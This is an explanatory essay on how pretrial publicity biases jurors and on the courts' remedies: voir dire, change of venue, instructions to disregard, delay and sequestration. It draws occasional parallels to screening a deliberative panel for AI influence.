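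Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who voted with the majority, thought the judge in Mu'Min's case knew enough because he had all 47 articles. Marshall answered that the articles did not show which jurors had read which stories, and he seems right. Someone who knew only that a prisoner had killed a shopkeeper and someone who had read the headline "Murderer confesses to killing woman" could both have told the judge that they had heard about the case and would be fair. O'Connor's approach might still work if the judge assumed that every exposed juror had read the worst of the coverage. But Marshall thought at least two of the stories disqualified anyone who had read them, so on his view the judge would then have had to excuse all eight exposed jurors.

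The trial that the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed in *Skilling v. United States* (2010) had more elaborate screening. Jeffrey Skilling, a former chief executive of the bankrupt energy company Enron, faced fraud charges in Houston, where the company's collapse had affected many people. Prospective jurors completed a 14-page questionnaire with 77 questions, which the judge had adapted from Skilling's proposals. The judge then questioned jurors individually, but this took only five hours. Skilling complained that the court had taken people at their word when they said they could be fair. The Supreme Court found the process adequate. The questionnaire had already helped the court identify people it could excuse, and the judge had seen each remaining juror face to face.

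The Court also refused to presume prejudice. It gave weight to Houston's size, the absence of anything like a televised confession, and the four years between Enron's bankruptcy and the trial. It gave particular weight to the jury's acquittal of Skilling on nine insider-trading counts. The acquittals are weaker evidence than they seem, because jurors can separate strong charges from weak ones and still be readier to convict on the strong ones than they would have been without the news. Acquittals also can't help a judge decide before the trial whether to move it. The Jury Expert notes that the majority did not decide whether prosecutors can rebut a presumption of prejudice. Justice Samuel Alito thought they could, because careful voir dire can often produce an impartial jury even in a hostile community.

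The question about content came up again in *United States v. Tsarnaev* (2022), the U.S. Supreme Court case of the surviving Boston Marathon bomber. The trial judge called 1,373 people and gave them a form with about 100 questions, including which news sources they followed, how much coverage of the case they had seen and whether it had led them to form an opinion. He removed a question asking people to list the facts they had learned about the case, because he expected it to produce unmanageable data of little value. The answers reduced the pool to 256, and three weeks of questioning in person reduced it to 12. During that questioning, the judge let defence lawyers ask some individuals what they had seen or heard.

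According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Supreme Court Overturns Appeals Court Decision Reversing Death Sentence in Boston Marathon*, the appeals court found that nine of the 12 jurors had never had to describe what they had read or heard. It reversed Tsarnaev's death sentences partly for this reason, but the Supreme Court restored them by six votes to three. The Supreme Court reasoned that asking jurors to describe this coverage put the emphasis on what they knew rather than on whether they were biased, and it held that appeals courts may not impose a general rule requiring such questions. *Twitter Taint* (Kistler, 2024) points out that *Mu'Min* had left open how extensive publicity must be before a judge has to allow questions about its content. Kistler argues that Tsarnaev's case seemed the most likely to force an answer, but the Court did not give one.

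### Why a promise of fairness is weak evidence

When a lawyer challenges a juror for cause because the juror admits to a leaning, the judge can ask whether the juror could still put it aside and follow the evidence. Lawyers call this rehabilitation, and a juror who promises to do so may be able to serve. Indiana had written a version of this into law by the time of *Irvin*. A juror whose opinion came from newspapers or rumour could sit if he stated on oath that he felt able to give an impartial verdict and the judge was satisfied. The law did not extend this to jurors whose opinions came from talking to witnesses.

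Virginia Courts published an example in which a prosecutor questioned a prospective juror who was "probably more leaning towards guilty" but didn't know enough to be sure. The prosecutor first got the juror to agree that anything heard outside the courtroom was not evidence, then asked whether the opinion was so firmly rooted that the juror could not put it aside. The juror didn't think so. Answering otherwise would have meant professing a closed mind in front of strangers. Nothing in the exchange gave the juror a reason to think differently about the defendant's guilt, so the leaning may well have survived the questioning.

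Jurors' descriptions of their own impartiality can be wrong for several reasons. In *Irvin*, the Court did not doubt the jurors' sincerity, but it thought that jurors often say they are fair because they have to declare it in front of other people. Marshall collected similar remarks from earlier opinions. A juror may want to hide a bias, be too proud to admit it, or not know it exists.

A juror who mistakes a news claim for testimony (a source-memory error) will believe that the verdict rests on the evidence. So will a juror who reads new evidence as favouring the side they already lean towards (predecisional distortion). Asking either juror to promise to follow the evidence does not help much, because both think they are following it.

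Reviews of the research suggest that such promises are unreliable. The book chapter *Pretrial Publicity’s Effects on Jurors’ and Judges’ Decisions* (2024) concludes that many jurors believe they can ignore what they have read, that many judges believe they can rehabilitate jurors who have seen coverage, and that both beliefs are typically wrong. Temple Law School's *Your Bias Is Rubbing Off on Me* (2019) cites an experiment by Ruva and Coy as evidence that asking jurors to disregard publicity has limited effect. That experiment compared people who had read different stories, so it is only indirect evidence about the effect of a judge's questions.

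Voir dire can also help by removing biased jurors, even if it changes no one's mind. How well this works depends on how many of them the questions identify. Suppose that coverage has biased 40 out of 100 prospective jurors, and that 10 of the 40 realise it and say so. After the judge excuses those 10, 30 of the remaining 90 are biased, so the proportion falls only from 40% to 33%. Suppose that content questions then expose half of those 30, but also lead the judge to excuse 15 of the 60 unbiased people. The proportion falls to 25%, and a jury of 12 would have three biased members on average, compared with four if the judge had relied only on jurors' promises to be impartial.

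The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that excusing only people who admit to a bias achieves little if most biased people are unaware of it, and that more searching questions also remove people who would have been fair. Choosing a group with no biased members is much harder than reducing their number. Twelve people drawn at random have at least an even chance of including no biased member only if less than about 6% of the pool is biased. For a panel of 50, the figure is about 1.4%.

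Judges can partly answer this, because they watch jurors speak and don't rely on the words alone. O'Connor thought that a juror's tone of voice might reveal an opinion the juror had not admitted. The Court has also argued, in *Mu'Min* and *Skilling*, that a local judge has a good sense of how far the coverage reached and how strongly it might affect people. These are reasonable grounds for trusting a trial judge more than an appeals court that reads a transcript years later, but they are less convincing grounds for trusting the juror's promise. Watching people may help a judge notice hesitation or catch a lie, but a juror who is sincerely mistaken will look sincere. A local judge may also have absorbed the same coverage, and the 2024 chapter treats judges' decisions as open to its influence too.

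Locatelli found that asking mock jurors for an early verdict made no difference, which is evidence against another possible objection to detailed questioning, that it makes people commit to an opinion they would otherwise have dropped. A more plausible danger is that jurors will educate one another, but judges can deal with this by questioning them separately. According to Marshall, several states already required separate questioning in at least some cases.

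The courts' best argument against requiring jurors to be ignorant of a case is that doing so would reduce one bias but might introduce others. In *Irvin*, only 50 of the 420 people who answered had no opinion. In the Sean Bell study, 85% of the New York participants already knew about the shooting. Jurors drawn from the remaining 15% would all have missed a major local story, and they might differ from their neighbours in age, education or interest in public life.

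Organisers of an AI-free panel would face a similar choice. People asked whether AI has shaped their views may say that it hasn't, which is the kind of assurance the Court distrusted in *Irvin*. Questions about behaviour, such as which tools someone used last month and for what, resemble content questions and should be easier to answer accurately. They would still miss AI output that people encountered without using the tools themselves. If organisers admitted only people who had never used a chatbot, they would probably recruit an unusual group. If that group's conclusions differed from those of an AI-assisted panel, nobody could tell whether the AI or the recruitment caused the difference.

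### Moving the trial

A change of venue doesn't require anyone to judge their own impartiality. A court can also leave the trial where it is and bring in jurors from elsewhere. Bakhshay and Haney (2018), as summarised in Palo Alto University's *Extra! Extra! Read all about it*, argue that the only truly effective remedy is to use jurors who have not seen the coverage, because the court then avoids the bias instead of having to cure it. They consider delay, longer voir dire and instructions to jurors mostly ineffective, and think these measures can sometimes make the prejudice worse.

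In their own study, the researchers examined what kind of coverage precedes a request to move a trial and whether judges respond to it. They collected 1,831 newspaper articles about 20 death-penalty cases in California between 1979 and 2005, in all of which the defence had asked for a change of venue. Each case had between 15 and 381 articles, with an average of 92. The researchers used 27 categories of content to record what each article reported, whether it was positive or negative, and whether its sources were on the side of the prosecution or the defence. The coverage was overwhelmingly negative. It relied heavily on police and prosecutors, described crimes and defendants in sensational terms, and included material that a court could exclude from the trial.

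Judges moved the trial in six of 19 cases (32%), but in none of those with the most negative publicity. This is surprising if judges grant requests according to how damaging the coverage is. But the sample is small, and the researchers chose cases partly because they could obtain the complete publicity files. Even if the 19 cases were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 54%. Judges may also have known things that the articles did not show, such as how many local people had read them. The researchers warn against drawing causal conclusions. Their data exclude television and radio, and most of the trials took place before social media.

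Judges may refuse to move trials partly because they treat voir dire as the test of whether a move is necessary. The judge in *Mu'Min* postponed his decision on the venue until he had tried to seat a jury, and then denied the request. In *Skilling*, the trial judge refused to move the case partly on the ground that effective voir dire would detect bias. Moving a trial could avoid relying on jurors' self-reports, but this approach makes the decision to move depend on them. That is sensible if jurors' answers are accurate, since there's no need to move a trial when 12 impartial people are available. If the answers are unreliable, though, a judge who fills the jury box has learned only that 12 people were willing to say they could be fair.

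Moving a trial can also fail because the new location is too similar to the old one. Irvin's lawyers got a change of venue, but the court sent the case only to the neighbouring county, a rural area of about 30,000 people that Evansville's radio and television stations also covered. When the defence asked to move the trial further away, the court refused, apparently because Indiana law allowed only one change. The four-week voir dire that seated eight jurors who thought Irvin guilty took place after the move.

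A change of venue therefore assumes that a less exposed population exists somewhere the court can move the trial to. In the Sean Bell study, Boston had such a population. Skilling's lawyers tried to show something similar by submitting experts' comparisons of attitudes in Houston and other possible venues.

How much a move helps depends on how large this difference is. Suppose exposure to damaging stories raises a person's chance of voting to convict by 16 percentage points, the figure from the earlier example with evenly split verdicts. Moving a trial from a place where 85% of people have seen the stories to one where 5% have would lower the average chance of a guilty vote by about 13 points (0.80 × 16). If the story is national and the proportions are 95% and 90%, the move would lower it by less than one point. That last estimate is probably too low, because people who live near a crime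 are likely to see more coverage of it and care more about it than people elsewhere who have heard of it. But the calculation shows why moving a trial helps much less when everyone has received the same information.

Moving is less likely to help a panel that wants to avoid AI influence. Publicity about a murder usually has a local centre, so a court can move the trial away from it. AI-shaped information has no obvious local centre, because people in different towns may use the same assistants and read text from the same systems. Organisers could look for a community that uses AI less, but they would have to measure its exposure rather than assume it is low. Such a community would probably also differ from others in ways that affect its members' views on policy.

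## Why instructions to disregard fail, and what delay and balance can do

Questioning jurors and moving the trial often fail to keep out people who know something about the case, as eight of the 12 jurors did in Mu'Min's trial. Courts usually tell these jurors to ignore what they know. In experiments this rarely removes the bias, partly because a news story can change how a juror interprets the evidence, and ignoring the story afterwards doesn't undo that. Postponing the trial seems to work better against factual stories than emotional ones. Reading coverage of both sides reduced bias in one experiment, but a court can't easily arrange that.

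### How a news story affects a verdict

Suppose a man is on trial for burning down his restaurant to collect the insurance money. Months earlier, a news site reported that he had once threatened his business partner with a knife. Nobody mentions the threat at the trial, but it could still affect a juror who read the report.

The juror may forget where the claim came from. The business partner testifies, but only about the restaurant's debts. During deliberation, the juror remembers the knife and the partner in the witness box, and concludes that the partner told the court about the threat. An instruction to use only trial evidence does nothing to correct this source-memory error.

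Researchers look for these errors by testing memory after the trial. Jackson (2019), in *Mitigating Pretrial Publicity with a Cognitive Interview*, gave participants 40 statements to sort by source. Ten came from the trial, ten from news articles, ten from both and ten from neither. Ruva and Hudak, in *Pretrial Publicity and Juror Age Affect Mock-juror Decision Making*, found that people who had read about the case were less accurate at attributing trial information to the trial, as were older jurors.

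Mock jurors in Ruva and McEvoy's experiment also misattributed news claims to the trial. Half of them gave their verdicts and took the memory test immediately after the trial, and the other half did so two days later. The delay significantly increased source-memory errors but did not change ratings of guilt. This is some evidence that the errors are not the main cause of biased verdicts, because if they were, more errors should have meant more bias. But some participants had read stories favouring the defendant, so extra errors could have raised some guilt ratings and lowered others. A 2015 experiment by Ruva and Guenther, which Jackson describes, did link more source-memory errors to higher guilt ratings.

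The knife report can also change how the juror interprets other evidence. If an accountant testifies that the restaurant was losing money, the losses could be a motive for arson or normal for a restaurant. A juror who already leans towards guilt is more likely to see a motive, an effect called predecisional distortion. Hope, Memon and McGeorge (2004), in *Understanding pretrial publicity*, studied it in 116 jury-eligible university students. Those who had seen damaging publicity convicted more often and distorted the testimony more in the prosecution's favour. The analysis indicated that the publicity affected verdicts through this distortion.

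Distortion can turn a slight leaning into a strong one. Suppose the knife report moves a juror from 50% to 55% confident of guilt, and six witnesses then give testimony that an unbiased listener would find neutral. The juror hears each witness as slightly helpful to the prosecution and multiplies the odds of guilt by 1.2 each time. The odds rise from 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, to 1.22 × 1.2⁶, or about 3.65, which is a probability of 78%.

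Suppose the judge then tells the juror to disregard the report, and the juror removes exactly what it contributed at the start. The odds fall to 1.2⁶, or about 2.99, so the juror is still 75% confident of guilt. These numbers are invented, but they show how a juror could follow the instruction perfectly and keep almost all of the bias. By then, most of the bias comes from how the juror interpreted the witnesses, which the instruction doesn't cover.

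The report may also affect how the juror feels about the defendant. A juror who is angry about the knife may not believe him when he testifies that faulty wiring started the fire. In their 2011 experiment, Ruva and colleagues measured mock jurors' emotions before they read the news, immediately afterwards and again after the trial. Publicity favouring either side affected jurors' anger and positive emotions, how credible they found the defendant and how much they distorted the evidence. All of these helped explain the effect on guilt ratings. But such analyses can't fully separate cause from effect, since a juror may distrust a defendant because she has already decided he is guilty.

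These processes probably reinforce one another. Palo Alto University summarises a theory that jurors understand a trial by building a story of what happened. According to this theory, publicity can supply part of that story or fill gaps in the evidence. One of Jackson's results fits this theory. Participants who had read damaging articles about the defendant wrongly recognised about 2.3 of the ten new statements, compared with about 1.2 among those who had read about unrelated crimes. The new statements generally matched what participants knew about the defendant, so some people may have accepted them because they fitted the story. Those who read the damaging articles may also have made more mistakes because they had read more about him and could think of more places a statement might have come from.

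### Telling jurors to ignore what they know

Instructions to disregard are familiar in American trials. When a judge rules testimony or an exhibit inadmissible after jurors have heard or seen it, the judge tells them to ignore it (Sklansky, 2015). Judges give similar instructions about news coverage.

Kramer, Kerr and Carroll (1990), in *Pretrial publicity, judicial remedies, and jury bias*, tested whether an instruction to disregard publicity or a delay works better against one kind of publicity than another. The factual publicity contained incriminating information about the defendant, while the emotional publicity did not directly incriminate the defendant but was likely to arouse negative feelings. The mock jurors were 617 adults from jury rolls and 14 university students. The instruction did not reduce the effect of either kind of publicity. A delay of several days between the publicity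 and the trial worked against factual publicity but not emotional publicity.

An instruction might work better if jurors heard it before the evidence, while they could still avoid distorting that evidence. Bornstein and colleagues tested this in a second experiment based on the lawsuit against a chemical company. They gave 202 students either the neutral article or the one that damaged the company. Some students also heard an extra instruction to judge only from the evidence and not to use newspaper or television reports, or their reactions to them. They heard it either after reading the trial summary or both before and after. The other students did not hear it.

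Among students who had read the damaging article, 79% found the company liable, compared with 53% of the others. The instruction did not significantly narrow this gap, whether students heard it once or twice. Hearing it twice seemed to make students more favourable to the company overall, with 55% finding it liable, compared with 69% of those who heard the instruction only at the end and 74% of those who never heard it. This difference in verdicts just missed statistical significance, but a similar pattern in ratings of how likely the company was to have caused the cancer was significant.

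An instruction can therefore help a defendant without removing the bias. Suppose it lowers findings of liability from 85% to 65% among people who read damaging stories, and from 60% to 40% among people who didn't. The defendant is better off, but the stories still raise findings of liability by 25 percentage points. But Bornstein and colleagues had only about 34 people in each combination of article and instruction, so they could have missed a moderate reduction in the bias.

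The Sean Bell study has a different limitation. It does not describe a group that went without instructions. Daftary-Kapur and Penrod conclude that instructing participants to decide on the trial evidence alone did not reduce the bias, but the bias might have been larger without the instructions. The study does show that a substantial bias remains despite instructions, even when jurors hear weeks of evidence.

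### Inadmissible evidence and the effect of a reason

*The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 175 statistical tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably moved verdicts in the direction it suggested, and telling jurors to ignore it did not effectively eliminate the effect, though the instruction may have reduced it somewhat.

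Legal training doesn't seem to solve the problem. In a 1994 experiment by Landsman and Rakos, which Bornstein and colleagues describe, judges and potential jurors read about a product liability case. Both groups found the defendant liable more often after seeing damaging information, even when told to exclude it.

Inadmissible evidence is like publicity because jurors know something the law forbids them to use. It should be easier to disregard in some ways, because jurors have just heard it, know where it came from and can tell exactly what the judge means. News coverage may have reached them months earlier, through many reports that the judge has never seen. But inadmissible testimony comes from a witness in court, which may make it more persuasive than a news report. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence that people struggle to disregard information on request, but we can't use it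 to estimate how much publicity would still affect jurors after they were told to disregard it.

Whether jurors disregard evidence seems to depend on why it was excluded. *Effective?* (2019), a blog post about juries, quotes a 1997 study by Kassin and Sommers in which jurors followed an instruction to disregard evidence that lacked credibility, but not evidence excluded on a legal technicality. This makes sense if jurors mainly want to reach the correct verdict. They would then have good reason to ignore a mistaken witness, but not a genuine confession that the police obtained improperly, because ignoring it could free a guilty person.

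A judge could apply this to publicity by explaining that the press got something wrong. In the arson case, that explanation would work only if the report of the knife were false or doubtful. If the man did threaten his partner, the judge can say only that the threat is not evidence of arson, and some jurors will disagree. By giving a specific explanation, the judge would also reveal the knife to jurors who had missed the report.

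### When instructions backfire

Lieberman and Arndt (2000), in a review cited by Stetson University (2025), found that most research shows jurors failing to follow instructions to disregard inadmissible evidence. They described these instructions as relatively ineffective at best, and warned that at worst they may lead jurors to pay more attention to the evidence.

Lieberman and Arndt, according to Jackson, proposed reactance as one explanation. People who feel that someone is restricting their choices may do the opposite of what they are told. A juror who takes seriously the duty to find the truth could resent a judge's order to ignore some relevant facts, and give those facts more weight.

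Ironic suppression could lead to the same result in a juror who wants to obey. To avoid thinking about the knife, the juror has to keep checking whether it has come to mind, and each check is a reminder. Psychologists expect this to happen more when people are tired or mentally busy, as jurors are after a long day of testimony.

A respectful explanation should help if the problem is reactance, because it gives jurors less reason to resist. It might do little against ironic suppression, and repeating the instruction could then make things worse. *Can Jurors Ignore Inadmissible Evidence?* (Cope, 1988) describes two studies in which jurors could not disregard evidence even though they were willing to. Reactance does not explain those results well, but ironic suppression or predecisional distortion could.

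Instructions to disregard may also fail for a simpler reason. *Beyond Instructions to Disregard* points out that when a lawyer objects to testimony, jurors learn that the lawyer is worried about it, which can make the testimony seem more important. A judge who warns jurors about a news report could give them the same impression.

There is stronger evidence that instructions leave most of the bias in place than that they routinely add to it. In Bornstein and colleagues' experiment, findings of liability were less common, not more, among people who heard the instruction twice.

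### Waiting for the publicity to fade

A continuance gives jurors time to forget, but Kramer and colleagues' result suggests that it helps with facts and not feelings. In the arson case, the juror may have forgotten the knife by the time of trial but still think the defendant is violent.

This distinction may explain why Wilson and Bornstein found no significant difference between the effects of lurid and dry stories. Their experiment lasted about three hours, so neither kind had time to fade much. In Honess, Charman and Levi's longer simulation, only emotional news was linked to convictions.

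Other evidence gives less reason to rely on delay. *Pretrial Publicity, the Timing of the Trial, and Mock Jurors' Decision Processes* (Davis, 1986) compared neutral and negative publicity with either an immediate or a delayed trial. According to Daftary-Kapur and Penrod, publicity from a week earlier had as lasting an effect as publicity immediately before the trial. In their own study, bias persisted among New Yorkers, and they conclude that a continuance might not protect a defendant, though some of that bias may have come from recent coverage.

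According to Bornstein and colleagues, the 1999 meta-analysis by Steblay and colleagues found larger effects in studies with longer gaps between publicity and trial. This seems to contradict Kramer and colleagues, but the studies with longer gaps may also have used stronger stories or different participants. Kramer and colleagues varied the delay within one experiment, which is a better test of its effect. Still, they tested only one delay, of several days, and a real continuance may last for months.

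Longer delays could also make source-memory errors more common. Ruva and McEvoy found more of these errors after a two-day delay, but that delay followed the trial, whereas a continuance comes before it. A juror who remembers the knife but not the news site might more easily believe that a witness mentioned the knife. Whether delay helps would then depend on which the juror forgets first, the claim or its source.

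New coverage can also undo the benefit of a delay, because news organisations often return to a case as the trial approaches, and a story that repeats the old claims will remind potential jurors of them. A continuance is therefore most likely to help when the damaging coverage was factual and has stopped. It also means a longer wait for a defendant who is in jail.

Organisers of an AI-free panel could ask members to stop using chatbots for some time before they meet. Nobody has tested whether AI influence fades in the same way as the influence of pretrial publicity. If it does, members would be more likely to forget particular claims than to lose the attitudes those claims encouraged. After a few weeks without chatbots, they might have forgotten an invented statistic but still have the impression that one side of a policy debate is unreasonable.

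### Training jurors to resist bias

Courts have tried teaching jurors about bias as well as telling them to avoid it. The federal court for the Western District of Washington made an educational video to reduce jurors' implicit biases, which they may not know they have. In *Trial by Tabloid*, Jones, Wong and colleagues tested whether the video also reduces bias from pretrial publicity. They randomly assigned 330 undergraduates to read either stories about a case or unrelated articles. About nine days later, the students saw a murder trial, and a randomly assigned group watched the video first.

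The video did not reduce the bias, and the researchers suggest that a more tailored approach may be needed. A juror can't learn from a general warning about bias that the accountant's testimony sounded worse than it should have, or by how much.

Jackson tried a more specific exercise to help jurors keep news and evidence apart. She adapted it from the cognitive interview, which police use to help witnesses remember more by having them imagine themselves back at the scene and report every detail. Of the 163 students who took part, some read eight damaging articles about a man accused of murdering his wife, while others read about unrelated crimes. A week later, some spent about 20 minutes on a written version of the interview. They pictured where they had been while reading and how they had felt, wrote down everything they could remember from the articles, then repeated both steps. All the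 students received the standard instruction to use only the trial evidence and watched a 29-minute video of the trial.

| Articles read | Interview | Participants | Guilty verdicts |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Damaging | No | 38 | 76.3% |
| Damaging | Yes | 45 | 51.1% |
| Unrelated | No | 38 | 47.4% |
| Unrelated | Yes | 42 | 61.9% |

Despite the instruction, people who had read damaging articles convicted far more often than those who had not, when neither group had the interview. The interview cut guilty verdicts among readers of damaging articles by 25 percentage points. This is a large effect, but with groups this size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 45 points. Jackson had also calculated that the study needed at least 180 participants.

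The interview did not work the way Jackson expected. It had no effect on source memory, and among people who had read the damaging articles, those better at identifying trial information convicted more often. Participants who did the interview also heard that its purpose was to keep the articles separate from the trial. That explanation alone could have changed their verdicts. A later experiment could test this by giving one group only the explanation.

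Another reason for caution is that people who had read unrelated articles convicted more often after the interview, though the difference was not statistically significant. If we take all four rates at face value, the interview turned a 29-point bias against the defendant into an 11-point difference in his favour. The true effect is probably smaller, and courts have little reason to adopt the procedure until other researchers repeat the experiment.

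Combining measures may be more promising. *Can jurors disregard inadmissible evidence* reports two randomised trials of additions to the usual instruction. The first tested four interventions in every possible combination and found signs that they worked best together. The second compared conviction rates in a hypothetical murder trial among people who saw no inadmissible evidence, saw it without objection, saw it with the usual instruction, or saw it with the instruction and all four additions. The instruction worked better with the additions than alone. These results give some support to Bruschke and Loges's suggestion that remedies work in combination, although the trials concerned inadmissible evidence, not news that jurors had read beforehand.

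### Reading coverage of both sides

If negative stories push jurors one way and positive stories push them the other, reading both might leave them roughly where they started. Ruva, Dickman and Mayes (2014), in *Exposure to Both Positive and Negative Pretrial Publicity*, tested this by giving mock jurors eight stories over 10 to 12 days. Some read only negative, only positive or only unrelated stories. Others read both negative and positive stories, either alternating between them or finishing one kind before starting the other.

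Reading only negative stories made people more likely to convict than reading unrelated stories did, and reading only positive stories made them less likely to. Reading both kinds, in either order, reduced or eliminated the bias in verdicts. Mixed readers' verdicts were closest to those of people who had read unrelated stories. Mixed readers also made a smaller proportion of serious source-memory errors than people who had read only one side.

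People who read eight stories split between two sides saw fewer negative stories than people who read eight negative ones, and this could explain part of the improvement. The result therefore does not show that opposing stories correct each other. To test whether they do, researchers could compare people who read four negative and four positive stories with people who read four negative and four unrelated ones.

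The order of the stories can still matter. In the 2014 experiment, people who had alternated between the two sides gave guilt ratings that leaned towards the most recent stories. *Timing and Type of Pretrial Publicity Affect Mock-Jurors' Decisions and Predecisional Distortion* (Ruva, Mayes and colleagues, 2012) used the same schedule and found that, while people were reading, the latest stories had more influence on which side they thought was ahead. Their verdicts and their distortion of the stories depended more on what they had read first. People who had read the same stories in a different order reached significantly different verdicts.

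Distortion could explain why the first stories matter so much. If the first few articles describe the restaurant owner as violent, a later article about his charity work may look like an attempt to improve his image. A reader who saw the charity article first might instead wonder whether the knife story was exaggerated. Giving each side equal space therefore doesn't guarantee equal influence.

Age may also matter. Ruva and Hudak found that negative publicity significantly affected only younger jurors' verdicts, and positive publicity only older jurors'. Equal amounts of each might therefore leave younger jurors leaning against the defendant and older jurors leaning in his favour. This is only a possibility, because a significant effect in one age group but not the other does not prove that the groups differ.

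Courts can make little use of this remedy, since a judge can hardly order jurors to read favourable articles about a defendant. The trial does present both sides, but the jurors have usually read the news first. Organisers of a deliberative panel have more freedom, because they choose the briefing materials and can vary their order between members. But to offset an earlier influence, they would need to know which way it had pushed people. A judge can usually tell from the headlines which side the coverage favours, but a chatbot may have encouraged one panel member to support a policy and another to oppose it.

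### Choosing a remedy

When jurors have already seen damaging coverage, the judge's best choice depends on what it contained. If it made a false claim that most of the jurors have seen, telling them it was false should work better than forbidding them to use it. If it reported accurate but inadmissible facts, postponing the trial has some experimental support, provided the coverage has died down. Instructing jurors both before and after the evidence takes almost no effort and may make them more cautious about finding against the defendant, but the judge shouldn't assume it has removed the bias.

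Emotional coverage is the hardest kind to counteract once jurors have seen it. In Kramer and colleagues' experiment, neither an instruction nor a delay reduced its effect. Only small or indirect studies support the measures that might work better, so finding jurors who have not seen the coverage probably helps more than trying to correct those who have.

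## How sequestration works, what it costs and why it declined

Sequestration is meant to keep jurors from hearing about a case outside court once the trial starts. It shuts out most news and conversation, but it can't remove what they learned before jury selection, and it is expensive and hard on them. There is very little evidence about whether it changes verdicts. American courts now rarely sequester a jury for a whole trial. New York, which once required sequestration during deliberations in every criminal case, relaxed the rule without the rise in mistrials that some had predicted.

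### Full sequestration and milder forms

In full sequestration, jurors live in a hotel from the start of the trial until the verdict. A court can also let jurors go home each night while they hear the evidence, and move them to a hotel only if they haven't agreed by the end of the first day of deliberations. Ohio requires this in death-penalty cases. Jurors in the trial of Michael Grevious II, who was accused of ordering a fatal shooting, came to court with packed bags, according to the Journal-News' *5 things jurors in Hamilton death penalty trial will be without*.

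Under partial sequestration, jurors go home every night. Food Safety News' *Judge sequesters the Blue Bell jury* (2022) describes a federal case against the retired president of an ice cream company. Jurors were in their third day of deliberations when the judge ordered them to stay together from when they reported to the jury room until he released them each day. This could stop a reporter from approaching a juror at lunch, but jurors could still read the news that night. An eight-hour court day leaves them unsupervised for the other sixteen hours, when people probably follow most of their news.

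Judges sequester juries to protect jurors as well as to shield them from publicity. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Despite Perks, Sequestration Is a Gilded Cage, Jurors Say* (1995), veteran court watchers could recall only four sequestered juries in the Los Angeles area in the 25 years before O.J. Simpson's murder trial. In two of those trials, the judges mainly wanted to protect the jurors. One was the federal trial of the police officers who had beaten Rodney King, and the other concerned an attack on a truck driver, Reginald Denny, during the riots that followed the officers' earlier acquittal.

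The table adds sequestration lengths from the Los Angeles Times' *Whose Trial Is It Anyway?* and from Singleton in *The Simpson Verdicts*. The newspaper's two articles differ on the Manson jury.

| Trial | Part of the trial | Length of sequestration | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles Manson, 1970–71 | Nearly all | 217 days or 8½ months | News coverage |
| Randy Kraft, 1989 | Deliberations | Two weeks | News coverage |
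| Rodney King beating (federal), 1993 | All | 57 days | Jurors' safety |
| Reginald Denny beating, 1993 | Deliberations | 15 days | Harassment of jurors |
| O.J. Simpson, 1995 | All | 266 days | News coverage |

### A day in the hotel

Each court sets its own rules, but accounts from these trials give a fair picture of the routine. In the Denny case, jurors received newspapers each morning with every article about the trial cut out. Guards drive jurors to court and back, and supervise them in between. In the Simpson trial, a dozen sheriff's deputies guarded 12 jurors and 12 alternates around the clock. Alternates hear all the evidence so that they can replace a juror who leaves.

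Sequestered jurors had little privacy in the evenings. Deputies removed the televisions, radios and telephones from the Simpson jurors' rooms. According to Law&Crime's *What It Was Like When O.J. Simpson Jury Spent 8 1/2 Months Sequestered*, the jurors could never lock their doors. They shared two television sets, watched only court-approved films and could not drink alcohol. The King jurors could not watch *Beverly Hills Cop*, in case it changed how they saw the police.

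The King jurors could phone home, but federal marshals listened on a separate line and broke in if anyone mentioned the case or the sequestration. One juror, Erik Rasmussen, saw his wife for an hour each Sunday in a hotel conference room. The marshal told Rasmussen that he had to watch the couple but that they could do whatever they wanted. The deputies in the Simpson case also planned supervised outings to places such as Universal Studios.

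The Kraft jurors had much more freedom. They could make private calls, close their doors when guests visited and watch television without a marshal controlling the remote. These freedoms could also expose them to news of the case, since nobody was listening if a visitor mentioned it. To isolate jurors tightly, a court has to intrude on their private lives. Otherwise it has to trust them, much as it would if they were at home.

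Information can reach jurors even under tight control. Carolyn Walters, the forewoman in the Denny case, noticed that the holes in her newspaper grew larger every day, and the jurors joked about whether there was any other news. She could tell from the holes how much coverage there was, even though she couldn't read it. In a case that followed riots, knowing that the whole city was watching might affect a juror's decision.

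Organisers also have many small decisions to make. Welty lists some from a guide to notorious trials by the National Center for State Courts, which advises American courts: whether jurors may jog outside, whether a guard must run with them, who pays for snacks and what happens when a juror has a family emergency.

### From the English jury to the American hotel

Courts confined jurors long before newspaper coverage was a concern. The jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that English jurors considering their verdict had to go without food, drink, fire or candle until they all agreed, unless the judge allowed otherwise. If they still disagreed when the judges were due to leave for the next town, the judges could take them along in a cart. Blackstone's main explanation was that confinement prevented drunkenness and needless delay, but it also had something to do with outside influence,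 because a verdict was void if jurors had eaten at the winning side's expense. Hunger and cold gave jurors a strong reason to agree, whatever they thought of the evidence. In 1870 Parliament let judges allow jurors a fire, as well as refreshments that the jurors paid for themselves.

The best-known American argument for protecting jurors from the press came from a case in which the judge mostly failed to do so. Sam Sheppard, an Ohio doctor, stood trial in 1954 for murdering his wife. Cleveland's newspapers had published the names and addresses of the prospective jurors, who then received anonymous letters and calls about the case. During the trial, the judge let the jurors go home at night and only asked them to avoid the coverage. A radio broadcast reported that a woman claimed to have had Sheppard's child. Two jurors admitted hearing it but said it would not affect them, and the judge let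 them stay.

The court did sequester the jury for its deliberations, which lasted five days. The bailiffs let jurors telephone home every day, but could hear only the juror's side of each call and kept no record of whom they called. In *Sheppard v. Maxwell* (1966), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction because of the publicity and the disorder in the courtroom. It thought the trial judge should have raised sequestration with the lawyers himself instead of waiting for a request. A new jury acquitted Sheppard later that year.

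Sequestering jurors only during deliberations can fail in two ways, and both occurred in Sheppard's trial. The jurors had been free to hear the coverage for weeks before they were sequestered, and they were allowed unmonitored contact during sequestration. Sequestering them for the whole trial and supervising their calls would have dealt with both problems, but not with what they had read before the trial.

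Ten years later, in *Nebraska Press Assn. v. Stuart*, the Court described sequestration as always available to a judge. The Court also thought isolation would impress on jurors the importance of their oath. This seems plausible for people who have to leave home and live under guard, but the same treatment could equally make them resent the court.

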